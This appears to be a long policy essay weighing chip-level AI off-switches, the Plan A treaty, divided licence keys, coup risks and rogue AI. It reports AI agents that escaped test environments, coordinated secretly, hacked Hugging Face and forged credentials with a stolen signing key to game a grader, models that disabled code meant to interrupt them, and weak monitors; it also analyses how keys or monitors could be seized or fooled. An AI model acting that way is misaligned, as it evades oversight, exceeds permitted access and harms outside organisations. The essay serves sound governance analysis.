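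Most of the protection would come from public access to records of AI research. A supplement to the plan, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, proposes separate data centres for research and for running approved models. The research centres would log all their work. Model weights, some training data and some settings would go into a sealed database that no person could read. Code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning would go into a second database, and anyone could request material from it. To stop thieves from smuggling out the weights, each centre would release only about one megabyte per second, or 86 gigabytes a day. People would bid for a share of this capacity, so a rich company could influence what came out first. It could not keep the material to itself, because a free public archive would receive a copy of everything released.

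These records would make it harder to hide a political bias or a secret loyalty in a model. The *Transparency Plan* goes too far in claiming that publication "basically kills this threat". Most of the training data would be in the sealed database, and one of the plan's designers concedes in the discussion of the reply to Krier that only AI systems could audit it fully. Somebody would then have to check the auditing systems for hidden loyalties. Kokotajlo, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), summarizes the plan as requiring companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", but the detailed proposal withholds more than that.

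Publishing research would also help people judge whether a shutdown was justified. When the US government banned Fable 5, outsiders could not check whether the model was more dangerous than its competitors. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* argues that this secrecy makes it easier for the government to bully companies. If research were published, a company could challenge the official explanation, and a judge could ask independent experts about it.

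The plan protects private use much less. Consumer services could run with "zero data retention", where the provider keeps no record of conversations, but only models behind the frontier would qualify fully. According to one critic, the plan would limit this guarantee to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about 0.6% of the total Stanford HAI estimated in 2026. A weaker, probabilistic guarantee would cover up to 100 million more, and up to 100 billion would have no guarantee. If all three groups reached their limits, about 0.1% of this computing power would carry any guarantee. Ordinary conversations might fit within that share, because robots and automated research would probably use most of the rest. But a business that needed the best models would have to accept monitoring.

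### The ban on new open-weight models

After 2030, Plan A would stop large companies from training new open-weight models. People could keep models they had already downloaded, and nobody would search their computers. Developers cannot enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy, and a secret project could use one as a starting point. Alexander also doubts that people would lose much from the ban, because companies may stop giving models away anyway once training costs $10 billion instead of the current $100 million or more.

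The ban would still remove an important protection against the state. A company with an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, where no provider can record the company's questions or obey an order to cut off its access. Defenders of open models compare them to strong encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it. If many ordinary people encrypt their messages, the government cannot treat encryption as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes under suspicion can switch to it. Old open models would offer less of this protection each year as the monitored models improved.

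Plan A offers published algorithms as a substitute for published weights. Its designers argue that users can learn more about a model's loyalties from its training code and data than from its weights, although some readers of their reply to Krier point out that researchers currently have more techniques for examining weights. Even if the designers are right about auditing, published algorithms spread power among companies and countries much more than among the people inside them. A university can download a finished model and run it, but to use a published method it would need the computing power to train its own model, which few organisations besides large companies and governments could afford.

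People who distrusted the AI services at home might still choose a foreign one. Alexander doubts that this would help Americans much, because foreign companies comply when the US government tells them to block American users. Some people could evade such a block, but that would take technical skill, as running an open-weight model does.

One of Plan A's designers has since said that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open models, and with a much larger private share of computing. He accepts that terrorists might eventually use open models to engineer pandemics, but thinks better defences might prevent the worst outcomes. If he is right, governments could limit AI development together without the ban, which increases their power at home.

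### Adopting only the parts that concentrate power

Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could pass the open-weights ban without the requirement to publish algorithms. Companies would then lose the right to release models, and nobody outside the leading firms would learn how to build one.

Critics of the plan argue that this is the likely result, because those who implement a plan can nearly always find a version that gives them more power. If China and the United States can verify each other's compliance without protecting consumers' privacy, neither has an obvious reason to protect it. The plan has elaborate measures to stop either country from abandoning the limits on AI, but nothing comparable to make a government respect its own citizens' privacy.

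A term of the treaty is more likely to last if the other side would object to losing it. China is behind in AI, so it would want to see American algorithms, but it would be satisfied if American companies showed them only to Chinese auditors. It would gain even less from protecting American consumers' privacy. One supporter of the plan replies that European governments would want to process their own secrets on European AI systems, so they would check that no government was spying on the others. That would probably protect government secrets well, but the governments would not have to extend the protection to anyone else.

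A government might also drop publication for legitimate security reasons. The *Transparency Plan* roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders if nearly all research were public, compared with about 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside secure sites and could send nothing out. Officials worried about secret foreign projects could sincerely prefer the closed system, which would still give both governments the verification they need. The supplement lists this system as compatible with Plan A but acknowledges that outsiders could not oversee it meaningfully. It also predicts that leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would dislike full publication.

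Supporters disagree about how much the plan depends on publication. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls publication the plan's "beating heart", while one of the designers says in the discussion of the reply to Krier that it is not "load bearing". The designer is probably right about verification, since two governments can check each other in private. But if the treaty can work without publication, governments can drop publication and keep the treaty, which is what critics fear.

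Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks Plan A would hold up fairly well even if it were implemented partially or poorly. His comments appear in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a collection of responses by the blogger thezvi. Greenblatt regards verification and very strong transparency as the core of the plan, so he is describing a flawed version that keeps both. His argument gives little reason to think that a version with verification but no transparency would hold up.

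### Whether the alternatives are just as bad

One of the plan's designers replies that governments could abuse any of the alternatives too. If countries race, fewer companies will have leading models, the public will know less about how they work, and a government can pressure those companies in secret. He concedes that a complete shutdown of advanced AI development would pose less of a surveillance threat.

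*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* adds that the US president already has most of the relevant powers. He can take control of a company's work under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, or use export controls to stop the company from releasing a model. The designers argue that the government can already see into American data centres when it wants to, and that Plan A's monitoring devices would also let the public and foreign governments see in.

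As one reader of the reply points out, however, a president who uses the existing powers faces political backlash and may lose in court. An official who wants a company's records today usually has to demand them from people who can refuse or alert a lawyer. If a monitoring device already copies the data, the official needs fewer people to cooperate. The legal authority would therefore be easier to use than the reply suggests, though the reply is right that little of it would be new.

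Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects that Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and prohibit unreasonable searches. thezvi answers that Naam compares the plan with a world in which AI develops at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. That criticism is fair, but Plan A's defenders can make the same mistake if they assume the plan is carried out in full and compare it with a realistic race. They should account for the chance that governments carry out only the half that concentrates power.

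Let *f* be the risk of lasting, uncheckable power under the full plan, *p* the risk under a partial version, and *b* the risk without either. If the chance of getting the full plan is *q*, promoting the plan lowers the risk when

*q* × *f* + (1 − *q*) × *p* < *b*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *f* is 10% and *p* is 30%. If *b* is 20%, the full plan must have a better than even chance. If *b* is 28%, a chance above 10% is enough, and if *b* is 12%, the chance must exceed 90%. The designer's reply that "every alternative faces the same danger" fully defends the plan only if *b* is at least as high as *p*.

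For someone who expects one company or government to win an unrestrained race, *b* may well be that high. The reply succeeds against a critic who shares that expectation and prefers the race. It is much weaker against someone who prefers a narrower agreement, such as one that verifies large training runs without monitoring everyday use or halting chips. That agreement would make states less secure against each other, but a government that abandoned the other terms would have less to misuse.

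### Dividing the keys inside one country

The threat of retaliation gives the United States and China a reason not to halt each other's chips. Buterin, in comments that thezvi reproduces, considers a mutual shutdown a big improvement on a switch whose holders can cut off their enemies and exempt themselves. But if the United States halted the chips of one American company, China would have no reason to retaliate and might welcome it, so protection against that kind of abuse has to come from within the country.

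A government could divide its keys among a regulator, a court and an independent body that reports to the legislature. If any one of the three could renew a licence, all three would have to refuse before a company's chips stopped. The government would therefore have to persuade the judges first. This would protect the company much more than ordinary court review, which would begin only after the chips had stopped.

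The division must also cover the key that signs firmware. Whoever controls firmware updates might be able to change the list of keyholders and make the court's key useless. The independent body needs its own staff and budget, and its members need protection from dismissal. Otherwise the leader could replace anyone who refused to cooperate.

Judges would find it hard to test a claim that rests on secret intelligence. The US court that reviews requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance approved more than 33,000 between 1979 and 2012 and refused about a dozen. Refusals were rare partly because officials changed or withdrew requests after the judges questioned them. Even so, a court that usually hears only from the government, with evidence the target cannot see, is a weak model for deciding whose chips to stop. Published research would help by giving the company and outside experts material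 they could use to answer the government's claim.

Longer licences would give courts more time. If a company's annual licences expire on different dates through the year, its chips would keep running for six months on average after a refusal to renew. With weekly licences, they would all stop within a week. Longer licences would protect citizens better, but they could not stop a dangerous project quickly, so a treaty designed for emergencies would probably require shorter ones.

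Limiting the controls to data-centre chips would keep governments from switching off people's laptops and phones. Alexander notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, and reports Plan A's estimate that someone would need to link 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. But the controls might expand if production of consumer hardware approached twice its current level. The plan would then consider limiting that hardware through tradable permits or redesigning it so that it could not train AI. The limit to data-centre chips also protects people less than it seems to, because most people use AI through data centres, and a government could cut off every advanced model they used without touching their laptops.

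The keys are only part of the problem, since someone also has to find illegal data centres. A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagines the US immigration agency getting a larger budget and a new mandate to hunt for them, and doubts that its officers would avoid mistakes. Another replies that the officers could close a data centre and send everyone home, which does much less harm than detaining people. The closure itself does less harm, but an agency with broad powers to search for hidden chips could use the search as an excuse to enter other premises.

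### An executive that commands the keyholders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could staff their institutions with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI capabilities that help them plan and carry out a coup. Episode 46 of AXRP (2025), an interview with Davidson, considers coups by heads of government as well as by companies.

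Divided keys work partly because keyholders can refuse an unlawful order. If a president replaced the staff of a licensing agency with AI systems that obeyed him, nobody there would refuse. Requiring human signatures would help if the president could not dismiss the signers. If the regulator, the army and the police all obeyed the president, protection would depend almost entirely on the keys held by the court and the legislature.

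An off-switch could also create the exclusive access to advanced AI that Davidson and colleagues fear. Judges, journalists and opposition parties may one day need advanced AI to investigate a government that uses it. A president who could halt the chips their AI providers use and leave his own running would have better analysis and planning than anyone trying to stop him. Constitutional checks developed when governments worked at human speed, so a court that took a month to rule might be too late.

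Letting any one of the three domestic keyholders renew a licence can protect citizens from an abusive shutdown, but it also lets the president's regulator keep the government's own chips running throughout a coup. The court and legislature could stop those chips only if the government needed their signatures too. A country could require only one signature for private chips but all three for the government's. That would give the other branches real power over an AI-run army, but few executives would accept it, and a dispute between branches could disable the army during a war.

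A president with obedient soldiers could also seize or destroy the court's key. Under the rule that any one signature is enough, destroying the court's and legislature's keys would leave the regulator as the only keyholder, so the president could halt private chips at will. Backup keys in secret or foreign locations would make this harder, but they would give whoever stored them some power over the country's chips.

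Divided keys and court review would probably restrain a government that still obeyed the law, and they would make an illegal attempt to use the controls easier to notice. They would not reliably stop an executive that already commanded the regulator and had enough force to take the other keys. With an off-switch, such an executive would not have to seize data centres one by one. The surest way to prevent this is to build controls that allow verification but have no means of shutting a chip down.

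A foreign government that holds a key might intervene instead. Under Plan A, China could halt chips being used for a coup in the United States, and the United States could do the same in China. But a foreign government would act in its own interest, and might prefer a dictator who offered it a favourable deal over a hostile democracy.

Another possible defence is for developers to train AI systems to obey the law instead of whoever is in charge, so that the AI would still refuse illegal orders from a president who used it to replace officials. AXRP lists the downsides of this idea as an interview topic. One difficulty is that people often disagree about what the law requires during a constitutional crisis, when the AI systems' decision would matter most. The defence also fails if the training does not work and the systems pursue aims that neither the law nor the president gave them.

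## How misaligned or rogue AI changes the balance

An AI system might seize power for itself rather than help a person seize it. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and rogue once it acts outside human control. If a rogue system could overpower every government and company, nobody could restrain it or undo its takeover. A worldwide halt to dangerous AI development might prevent this, and chip-level controls could help governments enforce the halt. But the same controls could give a rogue system, or people using AI, a way to disable everyone who might resist.

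### Halting development before a takeover is possible

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, wants governments to be able to stop dangerous AI development everywhere at once. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), lists four dangers that a coordinated halt would address: loss of control over AI, misuse, war and concentration of power. Under a halt, nobody would have superintelligence, so no company or state could use it to dominate the others, and no such system could escape human control.

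Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, calls this capability an off-switch. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he describes it as the technical, legal and institutional means to severely restrict advanced AI if governments decide to. This is broader than a feature of chips, and using it need not mean shutting down all AI development.

A halt has to be more intrusive if it begins after someone has trained a dangerous model. Before then, governments can concentrate on large training runs. Afterwards, they also have to control who runs the model and who trains it further, which means watching ordinary data centres. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that early, narrow oversight could spare people much harsher controls later. This is a serious answer to critics who fear permanent emergency powers, but it assumes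 that governments would keep the early controls narrow.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI, proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would be strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The paper acknowledges that such an agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but argues that the current course is more dangerous in that respect too.

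A halt might not need chip-level controls. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or verifiably closing chip factories. But they put hardware-enabled mechanisms in their lowest category of readiness, for measures that lack even working prototypes. One of their plans would stop the production of new AI chips, and rival states could check for themselves that it had stopped. MIRI's proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, according to its designers. If so, chip-level controls would mainly let more data centres keep running under verified limits or make the halt harder to evade.

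### A switch that an AI system could seize

An operating licence has one advantage over an ordinary stop command: an AI that blocked messages to its chips would also block the licences they need to keep running, and so hasten the shutdown. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) describes experiments in which some models, given a task to finish, altered or disabled the code that would have interrupted them.

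That advantage lasts only while the signing keys are safe. An intruder who copied the keys and then destroyed the originals and every backup would eventually be the only party able to run the controlled chips, because everyone else's would stop as their licences ran out. Without these controls, an intruder would have to disable data centres one by one, and these have separate owners and different defences.

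Petrie would keep the keys for his embedded off-switch in special devices that sign messages without releasing the keys. He plans for attacks by a secret private project with a billion dollars and, more ambitiously, by a state, but he does not list an AI system as an attacker. Dividing the keys among several parties would help less against an AI attacker if the parties all relied on the same software, since one flaw could then expose every key.

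An attacker could also stop the chips without the keys, by cutting them off from the service that issues licences. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore contact. In an interview with Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, proposes that each data-centre chip should need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. The authorities could then stop a rogue system quickly, but a network failure of a few minutes would stop everyone else's AI as well.

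Using chip-level controls to halt AI generally could take away tools that defenders may need. After agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, its security team was already using its own open-source AI models to reconstruct the attack when OpenAI made contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure.

People with capable AI might attack the keys for the same purpose. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, found that criminals were using freely available AI tools to cut the time an attack takes from days to hours, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). A group planning to seize power might only need to disable its opponents' AI briefly. Instead of attacking the keys, it could also deceive the keyholders, for instance by fabricating evidence that a rival's data centre was running a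 rogue system.

### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents broke into real computer systems without permission several times in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the company's worst case. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway, and many that were supposed to work alone shared discoveries and divided up tasks on an improvised message board.

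The behaviour had begun during training, before the attack. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, but the agents had set up a new one by 8 July. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

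An OpenAI security alert prompted an investigation on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. Hugging Face had independently detected the intrusion into its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the correct answer but believed the grader also checked how they had found it. It did not, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents also began collecting access and credentials for the group instead of working on their own tasks. That is a modest sign of the behaviour that people who worry about AI takeover predict, but it is far from an attempt to seize power.

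Outside researchers have confirmed only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Evidence about the earlier warnings and the last week comes mainly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge its response, although much of what it disclosed is embarrassing.

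Other cases suggest that the problem is wider than one laboratory. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had left test environments and reached outside organisations' systems in July and August. He also reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw agents take unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, counts 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents and notes that the tests were permissive. The tests show what agents may do when given a lot of freedom, so 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often ordinary users' agents misbehave.

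The Straits Times reports that by mid-October, Anthropic had disclosed at least four cases of its models hacking outside systems, and OpenAI had apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website. CERT-In then announced that models under test had entered Indian organisations' systems and read confidential records. The victims had not noticed the intrusions and learned of them only because the AI companies reported them.

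### What the incidents show about keys

On 13 July, the OpenAI agents obtained a signing key belonging to the internal software service and used it to forge administrator credentials. A forged operating licence would work similarly, because a chip, like that service, would accept any message with a valid signature. The incident is direct evidence that AI agents can find and misuse a signing key that people have failed to protect.

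The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms* reports that the Indian cases involved credentials and keys exposed in places such as public source code, which CERT-In described as traditional failings. A government would presumably guard the keys to every AI chip much better, but careless storage is a common mistake, and persistent agents can search for such mistakes in many places at once.

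None of these incidents involved chip-level controls. No agent tried to switch off anyone's chips, and none faced a key inside a dedicated signing device or a rule requiring signatures from several governments, so the incidents don't show whether such protections would hold. They also provide little evidence about the keys built into chips, which an attacker might have to extract physically. An attacker who stole one of those keys could forge attestations but could not use it to stop other people's chips.

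The incidents are a stronger argument against some licensing designs than others. With a million chips, Petrie's embedded off-switch could require about 23,000 licences a second, which only an automated service constantly connected to the chips could issue. A signing device might prevent an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controlled the service could still use the device to sign licences. Buterin's weekly signatures would be easier to protect, since each keyholder could sign on a machine that never went online.

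### Pressure for fast stops by few people

Fear of rogue AI strengthens the case for letting very few people shut down AI chips. If a rogue system can spread within hours, waiting for several governments to agree may be as bad as having no off switch. Governments would then be drawn to rules that require few approvals for a shutdown, which are the rules most open to abuse.

OpenAI's response to the July attack shows how far this pressure could go. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be acting dangerously, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems. A company can reasonably use such rules for its own agents, but if they were applied to chips belonging to many owners, the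 monitor would in practice become a keyholder, and anyone who could fool it could stop other people's chips.

Current monitors are not reliable enough for that job. Axios reports that in ten trials on 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. A monitor tuned to catch more attacks would probably raise more false alarms, and each false alarm could halt somebody's chips.

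OpenAI's main problem was failing to recognize warnings, which acting faster would not have solved. A team inside the company saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warnings. OpenAI now says its improved monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If so, better detection could give several people enough time to consult, which would make a higher halting threshold less dangerous.

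American bills differ on who should decide when to shut down an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down advanced systems. In a catastrophic emergency, the homeland security secretary, together with other agencies, could order them to do so, according to Világgazdaság. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control mainly with developers. Neither description mentions a control built into chips. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an emergency-button bill in September.

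Developers may be too slow to stop their own systems. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, tells Hall that a shutdown costs a company money and competitive position, so it has little incentive to use a switch even if one is easy to build. That is a good reason to give governments some authority, but doing so would put the power to stop AI in the hands of a few senior officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that rehearsed such a decision. Participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

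MIRI's proposed agreement would make the United States and China the initial members of its executive council, partly because an agreement is easier to change quickly when few parties have to consent. Public alarm could help such arrangements pass. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. They also warn that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would stop or when using it would be justified.

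A time limit could allow a fast shutdown with less risk of abuse. One keyholder might be able to stop chips for 48 hours, after which the chips would restart unless a majority extended the halt. The rule would have to bar the same keyholder from ordering another stop straight away. The limit would make long shutdowns much harder to abuse, but two days might be enough to help a coup. A rogue system could also resume running after the automatic restart if investigators had not found it by then.

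### Chips that the switch does not reach

A chip-level stop would work best against a system running entirely on controlled chips. Officials would not need to know where it was, because the chips' licences would expire. A system spread over other hardware would survive. Barnett and colleagues think it may be impossible to track down a rogue AI running as many copies on personal computers, and they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. They suggest further research on last resorts, including cutting power to parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

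Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, a worldwide internet shutdown and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he concluded that none of the three is reliable and all could do enormous damage. A chip-level stop would be much less destructive, but people consider such measures because the system has spread beyond the machines anyone controls, and a chip-level stop would not solve that problem.

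Stopping the controlled chips could even leave a rogue system relatively stronger. Suppose 84% of the world's AI compute has the control, the share that two years of 2.5-fold annual growth would bring, and a rogue system runs on uncontrolled chips with 5% of the total. If keyholders stop every controlled chip, only 16% of the compute keeps running, and the rogue system's share of running compute rises from 5% to about 31% without it gaining any chips.

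A switch that disables controlled chips would stop a rogue system that ran only on those chips. In many other cases, the effect would be partial. A very large model would run poorly on scattered personal computers, so losing the best data-centre chips might badly weaken a rogue system even if some copies survived. But such a model could run well on older data-centre chips without the control, and a system that could plan ahead would have reason to move there before anyone used the switch.

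Keyholders could keep the defenders' chips running by stopping only the chips they suspected the rogue AI was using. But they would have to find the rogue system first, which removes much of the advantage of licences that expire everywhere. They would also need the power to shut off particular owners' chips, which is the feature that makes an off-switch most useful for political abuse.

### Shutting down data centres directly

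Governments and companies can already stop AI by cutting power or network connections to a data centre. Vermeer calls a local cut-off "technically trivial", although he considers a worldwide one almost impossible. Barnett and colleagues also consider it fairly straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres. Petrie describes direct physical control of data centres as the most straightforward way to govern them, but he proposes off-switches because owners often put chips in places with little oversight, and thieves or smugglers may move them.

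Direct shutdown works on chips of any age and needs no signing key that an attacker could steal. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that locks its operators out by changing the passwords on its servers, but an engineer can disconnect the power without a password. Direct shutdown also requires people at every building, which would slow both necessary and abusive shutdowns.

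Two cases from 2026 show how much governments and companies can do without chip-level controls. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the security alert and later deactivated and encrypted the research model most responsible. The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so the model was shut down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). An off-switch in the chips would have added little in either case, because the company was willing to comply.

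The rogue AI argument for an off-switch is mainly about people who won't help shut an AI system down. If a system escapes from a laboratory that does cooperate, the hard part is noticing the escape and finding every copy, and a switch helps with that only if the copies are on controlled chips.

Governments could also speed up direct shutdown by keeping a register of large data centres, testing emergency power cut-offs and deciding in advance which officials may order one. CERT-In recommends that AI developers give an independent operator the authority to end a test. Such measures cannot be applied to an undeclared data centre, and one state cannot impose them on another without threats or force. An operating licence could stop chips in undeclared data centres and in other states, provided the chips had the control and no keyholder blocked the stop.

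### An illustrative balance

To see how these effects combine, suppose that without chip-level controls there is a 10% chance that a person, company or state gains lasting domination and a 10% chance that an AI system takes over. The controls cut each risk to 7%, but add a 4% chance that someone seizes the controls and uses them to gain lasting domination. Suppose also that these outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added.

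If AI takeover counts as concentrated power, the total risk falls from 20% to 18%. If it does not count, the risk rises from 10% to 11%.

Let *H* be the risk of human domination, *A* the risk of AI takeover, *r* the share by which the controls cut each, and *s* the added risk of seizure. When takeover counts, the controls reduce concentration if

*r* × (*H* + *A*) > *s*.

When it does not, they do so only if

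*r* × *H* > *s*.

With *H* and *A* at 10% and *s* at 4%, the controls must cut the risks by more than 20% under the first rule and more than 40% under the second. The next table changes one input at a time. Negative numbers mean that risk falls.

| Change to the example | Change in risk if takeover counts | Change in risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 points | +1 point |
| Risk of AI takeover is 25% | −6.5 | +1 |
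| Risk of AI takeover is 2% | +0.4 | +1 |
| Risk of human domination is 20% | −5 | −2 |
| Controls cut each risk by half | −6 | −1 |
| Controls cut each risk by a tenth | +2 | +3 |
| Risk of seizure is 1% | −5 | −2 |
| Risk of seizure is 8% | +2 | +5 |

People who fear AI takeover would dispute the 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Both estimates cover catastrophe in general, so the probability of takeover could be lower. If takeover counts as concentration of power, the controls in the example help as long as its probability is above about 3.3%. Someone who considers rogue AI a fantasy would put the probability below that and reject the controls.

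The AI Futures Project would probably estimate a higher risk of human domination, because it expects the winner of a race to have the only superintelligent systems. Someone who doubts that a short lead can become permanent would estimate a lower one. For consistency, they should also lower their estimate of the risk from someone seizing the switch, since that too might give only a temporary advantage.

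Critics of off-switches, such as Castro and Reber, would object most to the 4%. Engineers might dispute the three tenths, because the controls are immature and would leave many chips uncovered. The two numbers may also be linked, because a more capable rogue system would be both harder to stop and better at capturing the keys. The controls could therefore be least useful against the systems people fear most.

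The example also assumes that only people might seize the switch. If half of the 4% came from AI systems seizing it, a count limited to human power would fall from 10% to 9%, because it would leave out half of the new danger. A definition that excludes AI takeover can therefore make a control look better than it is.

The definition of concentration of power need not settle whether to adopt the controls, because someone who doesn't count an AI takeover as one may still want to prevent it. In the original example, the controls raise the risk of lasting domination by humans by 1 point and lower the risk of an AI takeover by 3 points, so they are worth having for anyone who considers a takeover more than a third as bad as such domination.

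A different baseline could reverse that judgement. Suppose inspections and direct shutdown could cut both original risks by a fifth while adding only a 1% risk of abuse. The total risk would be 17%, compared with 18% for the chip-level controls, even when the risk of takeover is included. An off-switch that still added a 4% risk of seizure would then be the better choice only if it cut the original risks by more than 35%, instead of 20%.
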